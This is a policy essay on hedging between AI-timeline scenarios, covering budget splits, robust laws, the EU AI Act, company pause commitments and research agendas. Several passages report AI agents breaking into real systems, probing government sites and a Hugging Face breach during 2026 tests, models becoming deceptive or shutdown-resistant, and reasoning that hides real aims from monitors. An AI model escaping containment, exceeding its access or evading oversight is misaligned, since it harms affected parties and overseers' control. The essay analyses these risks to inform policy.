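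Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, since people would be least prepared for it. He suspects that AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging and are already betting on early arrival. So a ministry with no plan for AI in the next three years should write one, while a foundation whose grantees all work on the next three years should look for projects that take longer.

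Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Work that can start immediately has another advantage because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. Taking both into account, Ord guesses that someone whose best option needs five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

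The discount would be larger for a planner who expected agents sooner. If a project had a 60% chance of arriving too late, it would need to do more than 2.5 times as much good as an immediate one (1 ÷ 0.4) to be the better choice. Some long projects could achieve that. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he credits the organisation with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

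In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord warns against choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than to maximise impact. People avoid spending years on a project that AI might suddenly make pointless because they would feel like a "chump" if it did. But if a project would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative, and this risk halves its expected value, it is still five times as good. Choosing it could still be the right decision even if it turned out badly.

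Ord prefers to have different people specialise in different periods. He compares the problem to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a late one, but the same people don't have to do both. One researcher can work full-time on next year's models while someone else spends a decade building a career in government. But someone has to look at how people are divided across the periods, or everyone may choose the same one.

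### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

All these calculations start from guessed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers the risk from an asteroid using physics. Nobody has comparable records or theories for human extinction by AI, so forecasters fall back on personal judgement.

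Those judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the forecasting specialists put it too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two estimates differ at least a hundredfold, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

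We can't tell whom to trust on whether economic transformation or general AI agents will come first just because someone has a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

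Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who reject numbers still rely on estimates without stating them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI could increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. Numbers also show when forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Hickman worked, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some news outlets were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for stating estimates, but an intelligence explosion, unlike a war, has no precedents on which to base one.

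Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), observed that if people cannot estimate the risk, they also cannot be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The AI Futures Project also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's practice of labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

The objection to relying on forecasts is strongest against a government that wants to restrict people's freedom. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state needs reasons its citizens can accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. A foundation dividing its own grants doesn't need to meet that standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

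The probabilities in this example also concern the order of arrival. Past technologies and tests of agents give better evidence about that order than anyone has about extinction. There is much less evidence for the split between slow diffusion and rapid self-improvement, and the least for the leverage figures.

Dividing a budget at least requires less knowledge than predicting a catastrophe, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Taylor's value for the future in the 2027 scenario is almost five times MacAskill's, but they roughly agree on how it compares with the value for 2035. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they are colleagues who discussed the question.

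### When the guesses are too uncertain to use

A single figure can obscure how little a forecaster knows. Hajek and Strasser, two expert reviewers of an earlier AGI forecast, thought its final figure of 7.3% was far too precise for such a vague question and preferred a wider range (excerpted in the discussion of the Future Fund's 2022 prize for arguments about AI). A planner can apply their advice by calculating the shares of money and people at both ends of a plausible range.

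Suppose the planner thinks rapid self-improvement has a probability between 10% and 50% and a leverage between 1 and 4. The other two scenarios keep their probabilities in the same ratio and have a leverage of 1. The share of the budget for rapid self-improvement then ranges from 10% at the low end of both estimates to 80% at the high end, so the rule by itself gives almost no guidance.

The cost of a wrong split is more informative. With logarithmic returns, it equals the loss of this fraction of the budget:

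loss = 1 − exp(−Σ s × ln(s ÷ q))

Here s is the right share for each scenario, q is the share the planner used, and Σ means summing over all the scenarios.

| Share given to rapid self-improvement | Loss if the right share is 10% | Loss if the right share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 74% |
| 46% | 26% | 22% |
| 80% | 68% | 0% |

The original 46% is never ideal in this table, but it avoids losing most of the budget's value at either extreme. The largest losses come from nearly ignoring a scenario that should have received most of the money. Spending by other funders would reduce these losses by giving that scenario some support.

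Smaller errors waste little of the budget. A planner who used the first set of shares (19%, 35% and 46%) when the tools-first scenario actually had a leverage of 3 would lose about 12% of the budget. Giving each scenario a third would lose about 6% if the original weights were right, and about 2% if the leverage was really 3. A foundation that can't defend its weights could therefore start with equal shares and move away from them only for strong reasons.

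Minor news rarely justifies changing how money and people are split between the orders. In the Future Fund discussion, Cotton-Barratt explains that changing a probability by 10 percentage points is worth roughly 100 times as much as changing it by 1 point. The larger change moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar moved is also about ten times as large.

Equal shares don't help someone who can choose only one job. With the original weights, a specialised job on rapid self-improvement is better than one on tools first unless the leverage of tools first exceeds 2.4 (0.60 ÷ 0.25). Someone who thinks that leverage could be anywhere from 1 to 5 can't settle the choice between these two jobs by calculation. But a job that is at least 55% as effective in each of the three scenarios as a specialised one is the best choice throughout that range.

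## Choosing laws and policies that hold up in both orders

A funder can split a budget between scenarios, but a law usually applies in full whichever scenario occurs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some measures for containing a superintelligent system would make a world of ordinary AI tools more dangerous, and that some measures suited to ordinary tools could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A half-strength version of such a measure might cause the harm without providing the protection. Narayanan and Kapoor instead look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

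### A test for each policy

A planner can apply this idea to one specific measure at a time:

1. Write down what the measure would do in each of the three scenarios, and how. "Improves safety" is too vague to check.
2. Count its costs as harm, including delays and any power it gives to a government or company. Otherwise a useless law would pass the test.
3. Adopt the measure if it helps in at least one scenario and does no serious harm in the others.
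4. If it helps in one scenario and does serious harm in another, attach a condition. This could be an event that brings the measure into force, a date on which it lapses, or a limit on whom it covers.
5. Ask how hard it would be to undo, and demand stronger evidence for anything permanent.

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman use a similar method in their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sullivan is a former US national security adviser, and Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, leaving AI with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or planning to imitate them? Combining the two possible answers to each question gives eight possible worlds.

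Their advice on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, shows how the method works. These are the four worlds in which China is racing:

| Superintelligence? | Copying a breakthrough | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce |
| Yes | Easy | Useless if China has its own chips, but otherwise they may buy time |
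| No | Hard | Keep them, without obstructing American sales elsewhere |
| No | Easy | Little benefit, and possibly some harm |

The value of export controls depends at least as much on how easily others can copy a breakthrough as on how powerful AI becomes. People who debate the controls by arguing about superintelligence may therefore be missing their real disagreement, which is about how easy copying is.

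Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to start with the world it thinks most likely and test each major policy against it. It should then consider the most dangerous worlds, even if they are unlikely, and find out which policies work in several worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if its main guess were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world and intelligence agencies watching for signs of a shift from one world to another.

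Sullivan and Feldman's method is more widely useful than their answers, because they judge success partly by American advantage over China, a goal that a planner in Brazil or at an international foundation might not share. Their questions also don't cover whether superintelligence would appear before or after narrow tools have transformed the economy. A planner can keep the three scenarios and add the question about copying wherever it would change the answer.

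### Resilience and its four groups of measures

Resilience is the capacity of a society to withstand, limit and recover from harm, wherever the harm starts. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to precaution because an AI system's risks are hard to identify before people use it. They also consider it more dependable than legal liability, since a court may be unable to establish what caused the harm. Resilience still requires action in advance, such as a hospital making backups so that it can keep operating through a cyber attack.

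Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- preparing for particular harms, with early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI;
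- spreading AI and authority over it, through competition, open-weight models and several regulators instead of one.

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens. The fourth suits a world where AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

Most of the first three groups pass the test, but incentives for defenders need a limit. An AI tool that looks for weaknesses in a power company's software helps against attackers in every scenario, but an agent with permission to change the grid's controls could do great damage if misaligned. The subsidy should therefore pay for access to look for weaknesses, but not for access to change the controls.

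The measures in the fourth group differ greatly in how easily a government could reverse them. A government can merge regulators or change its competition policy, though slowly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Being ready to change course is therefore useful when setting up regulators but almost no help once such a model has been released.

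### What both camps endorsed

People who expect different futures are unlikely to support a policy for the same mistaken reason. That makes the joint article in Asterisk useful evidence of robustness. Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027* agreed that:

- developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe;
- independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end of it;
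- the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers;
- governments should employ people who can evaluate AI and follow its spread through the economy;
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions;
- governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

Auditing during training is especially important if general agents come first, because it also reaches the models that companies keep for their own research.

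The two camps also want information to flow quickly out of the companies, because secrecy would hinder oversight. They list capability trends, the rules developers try to instil in their models, alignment and control methods, and safety incidents. Companies could share all of this without publishing how they make their models more capable, so a carefully written rule could inform the public without helping rivals much.

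The camps also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and lets people learn about the technology. That could conflict with keeping AI away from critical systems if "critical" came to mean most of the economy. The *AI 2027* camp expects people might eventually be able to hand over important decisions, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. A legislature could include a standard of evidence for lifting the restriction.

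Both sides wanted action on transparency, auditing and protection for safety research, but their agreement has not produced much law. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of the three.

### The conflict over nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could require licences to build it, control chip exports, or prohibit open-weight models. These policies create the most direct conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing a seizure of power. If a few organisations controlled every dangerous agent, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but those organisations would also hold more power. The government that issued the licences could also favour its allies or punish its critics.

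Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration creates technical weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If most services ran on one AI model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could attack them all. With fewer developers, fewer researchers would also have the deep access that safety work requires.

The later essay makes the fullest case against what Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary intervention. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by asking whether it:

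- restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

A measure need not do all three, but the more it does, the stronger its justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent, since its basic techniques are widely known and other countries can match the best systems within months.

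A government determined to make nonproliferation work would therefore have to keep adding restrictions. After controlling chips, it might ban open-weight models, then limit online access to closed ones, then decide what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say where they would stop. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

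They don't reject every control. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think testing before release could give defenders time if governments do it well. But if a control delays attackers by only a few months, they want governments to use those months to build resilience.

### The strongest reply

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is mainly about misuse, where a company makes a tool and a criminal does the harm. If a misaligned agent breaks out of a laboratory, the company that trained it is directly responsible, so a rule for that laboratory doesn't burden an innocent party. The rule is also less speculative than it would have been a year ago, because several developers' models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. If Congress passed the rule after public debate, it would not fully meet any of the three criteria.

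Resilience also works poorly against irreversible harm. It relies on surviving a shock and learning from it, as people did with computer worms. A society that loses control of a rapidly improving system may not get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely superintelligence is, rather than about what would follow from it.

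Like uranium, the specialised chips on which Aguirre's proposed caps depend are physical goods that governments can control, at least until better methods make such chips unnecessary.

Other countries might also take extraordinary measures. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) argues that a country about to obtain superintelligence would create a national security emergency for its rivals, which might threaten sabotage. Refusing to plan for intervention would not prevent such threats, and it would leave officials to improvise under pressure, when they would be most likely to bypass legislatures and courts.

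This reply supports close supervision of the few laboratories that could start an intelligence explosion much more strongly than it supports broad limits on who may build or use AI. It has different implications for each of the three main proposals.

Licences are justified for the largest training runs and for using the resulting models to automate AI research. A law could exempt everyone else, allow appeals against licensing decisions and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. Those limits would reduce the risk that established companies use licences to keep out competitors.

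Export controls can delay the spread of a capability while chips remain scarce, but they won't keep it from attackers who can download an open-weight model. The controls are easy to revise, so officials can review them regularly.

A general ban on open weights is the hardest to defend. It would deprive defenders and researchers of models they can study, and a ban in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, such as Z.ai in China. A narrower rule could delay a model's release if testers found that it gave attackers substantially more help than anything already available. Narayanan and Kapoor call this added danger marginal risk and consider it a useful way to compare open and closed models. The rule would favor delay in doubtful cases because released weights can't be recalled, but it would allow most releases.

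### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and the models themselves. Its use-based rules prohibit a few practices and set duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. They also cover AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Its model-based rules cover general-purpose models whatever customers use them for, with extra duties for developers whose models pose systemic risks.

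The first track matters most if AI tools transform the economy before general agents arrive, because a hiring tool can treat thousands of applicants unfairly without being a general agent. If agents come first, the second track is more relevant, because a single agent may perform hundreds of jobs and regulators could not assess it adequately by looking at one use.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The new dates stand in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares them with the old ones:

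| Duties | Track | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | Use | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | Use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Use | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Model | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market to start marking their output as AI-generated. A new prohibition on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from the same date.

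The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the necessary authorities. Regulating AI by its use requires inspectors in every member state who understand schools, courts and factories, while one central body can supervise a handful of model developers. The EU's AI Office has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

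The law is therefore better prepared for an agent-first world than for a tools-first one, although nobody seems to have chosen that result. The delay will also have lasting effects, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems they use into line. If narrow tools transform Europe's offices and public services before then, many of them will not have met the new requirements when they were introduced.

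The model track also has a gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but a developer could have a much stronger model that it uses only for research and never sells. Companies may choose to go further, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might evade oversight. A law meant to cover an intelligence explosion should not let developers decide whether internal models are included.

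### Company pauses and conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular event occurs. A developer that makes one can continue while the evidence is reassuring, and has already decided what to do if the evidence changes.

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was a commitment of this kind. The company set levels of AI capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Similar frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

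On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and replaced the automatic pause with more flexible responses. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises were worthless.

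By contrast, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks and adopted a rule for future runs. Under the rule, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

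OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. Later in October, the company said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

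The two companies' decisions are easier to reconcile once we consider how long a pause lasts. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that paused for 11 days would have models that handle tasks about 7% shorter than they otherwise would. After a year's pause, the tasks would be roughly a tenth as long as they would have been without it. Anthropic's argument is therefore persuasive against a long pause that nobody else joins, but it doesn't justify refusing a short one to repair a specific fault.

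Anthropic's other answer is weaker. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed between July and September.

OpenAI's rule is also limited because it works only if the monitoring tools detect the problem, and Fortune points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real aims. OpenAI also decides for itself when a pause should end. The September pause is good evidence that the company will sometimes stop, but it doesn't give outsiders the power to make the company stop.

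For longer pauses, a developer could promise to stop if its rivals do. The earlier example of two firms that can test fully or skip tests shows why this might work. If firm A promises to test only as long as firm B does, B can no longer earn 4 by skipping tests while A tests. B earns 3 if both test and 2 if both skip, so testing becomes its better choice, but only if A can see what B is doing. Independent audits could supply that information, and without them neither firm has much reason to trust the other.

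*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. The leading companies had already signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) explains that OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. A large developer may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so legislators should not simply adopt the rules it proposes. They could still take the useful part of a company's promise, a clear trigger and a set response, and give an independent agency the authority to enforce it.

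### Applying the test

These judgements assume competent enforcement. A planner who expects a captured regulator or an abusive government should rate measures that give officials more power as more harmful.

| Measure | Tools first | Agents first, slow diffusion | Agents first, rapid self-improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps reveal misuse and faulty tools | Helps researchers learn how agents fail | Helps, and may give the only outside view of internal models | Adopt |
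| Technical experts in government | Helps | Helps | Helps if they are in place beforehand | Adopt now |
| Audits during training | Little effect | Helps | Helps most | Adopt for the largest developers |
| Defences for hospitals, networks and DNA suppliers | Helps most | Helps | Helps somewhat, but may come too late | Adopt |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Helps prevent accidents, at some cost in efficiency | Helps | Helps, but doesn't contain a laboratory system | Adopt, with a standard of evidence for lifting it |
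| Duties for high-risk uses | Helps most | Helps as agents spread | Little effect | Adopt, without exempting older systems indefinitely |
| Competition and several regulators | Helps disperse power | Helps | Could speed up a race and slow an emergency response | Adopt, with one agency able to act in an emergency |
| Open release of the most capable models | Mostly helps, but also aids attackers | Helps research, with growing risk | Could do permanent harm | Allow after testing for marginal risk |
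| Chip export controls | Delay useful tools as well as harmful ones | Buy time if copying is hard | Buy time, but may provoke rivals | Keep under regular review |
| Licences for the largest training runs and automated research | Harm, by adding cost and concentrating power | Mixed | Help most | Pass the law in advance, with a trigger and an expiry date |

The value of a trigger depends on how reliably it works. Suppose licensing is worth −2 if tools come first, −1 if agents come first and spread slowly, and +6 if agents come first and improve rapidly. With the earlier example's probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, licensing everyone from the start has an expected value of 0.85, even though it has a 70% chance of doing harm.

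Now suppose the licences take effect only after a warning of rapid self-improvement, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm in each of the other two scenarios. The conditional law is better if the warning comes in time in at least 53% of the cases where rapid self-improvement happens. If it comes in time in 80% of those cases, the law's expected value is about 1.35. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that a legislature choosing a trigger should first ask how often it would have enough warning to act.

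The law has to be in place before the warning comes. Even with broad political support, the EU took about eight months to turn the Omnibus from a proposal into law, which is quick for legislation. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that AI can handle would more than quadruple in that time.

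## Choosing research that pays off in both orders

Research usually takes longer than passing a law, and its results are uncertain. A planner therefore has to choose research agendas, such as learning how a model's internal workings produce its answers, well before it is clear whether economic transformation or general AI agents will come first.

### Three questions for any agenda

1. In which scenarios would someone use the results? The planner should be able to name the user, for example an official deciding whether the army may deploy a system.
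2. Will someone else do the work anyway? If so, extra money may only bring the result forward by a few months.
3. Can it wait? Later researchers will have better models to study and AI systems to help them.

A rough formula helps with the second question:

value added ≈ value of the result × chance that nobody else would produce it in time × chance that this project will

Suppose one result is worth 10, but there is a 90% chance that companies will produce it anyway. Another is worth 3, with a 20% chance that someone else will produce it. If each project has an even chance of success, the first adds an expected value of 0.5 and the second adds 1.2.

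Forethought points out that once AI can do this kind of research, its labour may far exceed whatever people do now on distant problems. A question that AI could settle in a week in 2030 isn't worth three years of a researcher's time today, unless somebody needs the answer sooner. But nobody in 2030 will be able to observe officials making decisions in 2026, and a court may need years to trust a new kind of evidence. Work like this has to start early, even if AI researchers are very good by 2030.

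### What industry will do anyway

Whether someone else will do the work depends partly on how important AI becomes before AGI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explained why in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect ...* (2022).

If AI has little economic effect until AGI appears, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the alignment research. But if weaker AI systems are already a big business, they will misbehave in some of the same ways as AGI, and companies will pay large numbers of people to fix the problems. In that case, outside researchers should identify the problems companies will neglect and work on those.

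Shlegeris describes this second situation as a collaboration across time with a larger group of researchers, who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. Choosing a project then requires predicting what people will do as well as how technology will develop. He changed his mind about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He came to expect that developers would use simple versions of such methods by default, since anyone with a useful AI system would use it to help check the next one. He was less sure that they would push the methods to their limits.

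The argument depends on companies earning money from AI systems whose faults people can see, not on a transformed economy. Such companies existed by 2026, even though general agents seemed likely to arrive before economic transformation. So his advice can also apply if agents come first, though industry may have less time to find the problems.

Company practice mostly supports him. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models' behaviour by training on their outputs, mainly inside the large developers. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader found that three works listed in one section had invented titles.

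*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. In a keyword search of all the generative AI papers, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

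Companies have since begun to fund some of the work they don't do themselves. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to study open-weight models. One suggested project is to train a model to defend computers better without making it much better at attacking them. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a British biosecurity laboratory. Because such funding changes which problems are neglected, a planner should check the list every year.

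Shlegeris's advice needs two cautions. A problem may be neglected because it isn't worth solving, so researchers still have to estimate the value of the result separately. Some work is also useful only if an outsider does it. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents, with Coefficient Giving among its funders. OpenAI could have investigated the same facts, but people would have had less reason to believe its conclusions.

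### What Google DeepMind leaves to others

One large developer's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, divides the work by who or what is at fault for each risk, because a hostile person and a misaligned system need different defences.

| Risk | Who or what is at fault | Google DeepMind's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with harmful aims | Test for dangerous abilities, then secure the model and restrict access |
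| Misalignment | The AI system | Improve oversight and training, and limit the damage if they fail |
| Mistakes | Nobody, because the real world is complicated | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | No single person, organisation or system | Out of scope |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because the plan covers only severe harm to humanity, and they expect mistakes to cause such harm very rarely. To limit mistakes, they recommend releasing systems in stages, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, and using separate checks on their actions. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone.

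This is a sensible choice for a company with technical staff and its own models, but it works better if general agents arrive before economic transformation than if they arrive after it. If narrow tools spread through hospitals and welfare offices first, many small mistakes could add up to great harm without any one of them being severe enough for the plan to cover. Hospitals, regulators and universities would then have to study those mistakes, while political scientists, economists and lawyers would have to do most of the work on structural risk.

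The plan leaves some technical work to others as well. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they prefer methods that fit today's training process and that a company could adopt at short notice. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also postpone studying goals that drift over time and new risks from superintelligence. A university or government that can fund a ten-year project is better able to do this work. The Alignment Project, an international coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute, is one source of public money. It supports four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

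These omissions matter more because other developers cover much the same ground. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, finds that developers' safety frameworks converge on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attack, and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination; the exceptions are NVIDIA and Cohere.

### Seven agendas compared

The answers below are judgements, and a planner with better information about a particular project should replace them.

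| Agenda | Where people would use the results | Who else is likely to do it | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Both orders, but mainly agents first | Companies and many academics | Partly, as AI may take over routine analysis |
| Science of generalisation | Both orders | Companies, where faults cost them customers | Partly, as experiments will get cheaper |
| Capability evaluations | Both orders | Companies, though not independently | No, because nobody can recreate today's baseline |
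| Automating safety research | Mainly rapid self-improvement | Companies, for work a computer can check | No, if self-improvement may be close |
| Tools for reasoning and coordination | Both orders, if users have them early enough | Companies, for popular products | Building them can, but earning trust can't |
| Studies of misuse | Both orders, but mainly tools first | Companies and governments, partly in secret | No, because defenders need current data |
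| Power concentration | Both orders | Few, since likely funders have conflicts of interest | Theory can, but legal limits can't |

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer models in full, while others apply simpler tools to one safety problem, such as a probe for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. According to the *Shallow Review* website, these simpler tools could quickly help researchers detect hidden goals. Whether economic transformation or general AI agents come first, inspectors could use the tools to look for a secret loyalty in a military system or unintended aims in an agent. The tools are useless if they stop working on each new model, or if nobody is allowed to delay a deployment because of the results.

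The science of generalisation is the study of how training on some cases changes what a model does in others. For example, researchers have found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or resistant to shutdown in general. Arb Research lists 17 outputs from 2025 on this effect, and only 4 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Companies have a commercial reason to study failures that annoy customers, but less reason to study whether honesty on easy questions carries over to questions nobody can check. That makes the second topic a better project for outsiders. Findings that hold only for small models, or for a training method that developers have abandoned, would be useless.

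Capability evaluations measure what an AI system can do, including dangerous things. A planner needs them to judge which order is under way, and Shah and colleagues use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers already run many tests before release, so outsiders add most by running independent tests, by testing people who use AI, as the virus-building trial did, and by measuring what happens after release. Rough classifications by Strauss and colleagues suggest that only 15% to 35% of papers on testing deal substantively with systems in use. An evaluation is worthless if its score predicts nothing outside the test, and nearly worthless if no one has agreed what to do when a model passes it.

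Automating safety research means having AI systems propose, run and check experiments that make later systems safer. It matters most if AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people have too little time to do the work. Companies will probably automate the parts that a computer can grade, so an outside team could instead collect hard safety questions with answers that experts have carefully judged as good or bad. The agenda fails if reviewers can't tell sound results from merely plausible ones, and it does harm if the same methods speed up capability research more than safety research.

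Forethought suspects that tools for reasoning and coordination, such as forecasting services and negotiation aids, could change how people understand the world before agentic superintelligence exists, perhaps as much as literacy or liberal democracy did. Companies will build the tools that many people want to buy, but they have little reason to publish evidence that their own products mislead users. Independent measurement of trustworthiness is therefore neglected, and it matters because even an accurate tool doesn't help in a crisis if officials won't rely on it.

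Studies of misuse examine what attackers do with AI and where their attempts fail. Most of the evidence is in developers' usage records. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access, in which verified academics get limited samples, auditors get fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators can demand records. Without such access, outsiders will mainly see the cases that companies choose to describe. The research loses its value if it covers only unskilled attackers or outdated models, and publishing too much detail could help future attackers.

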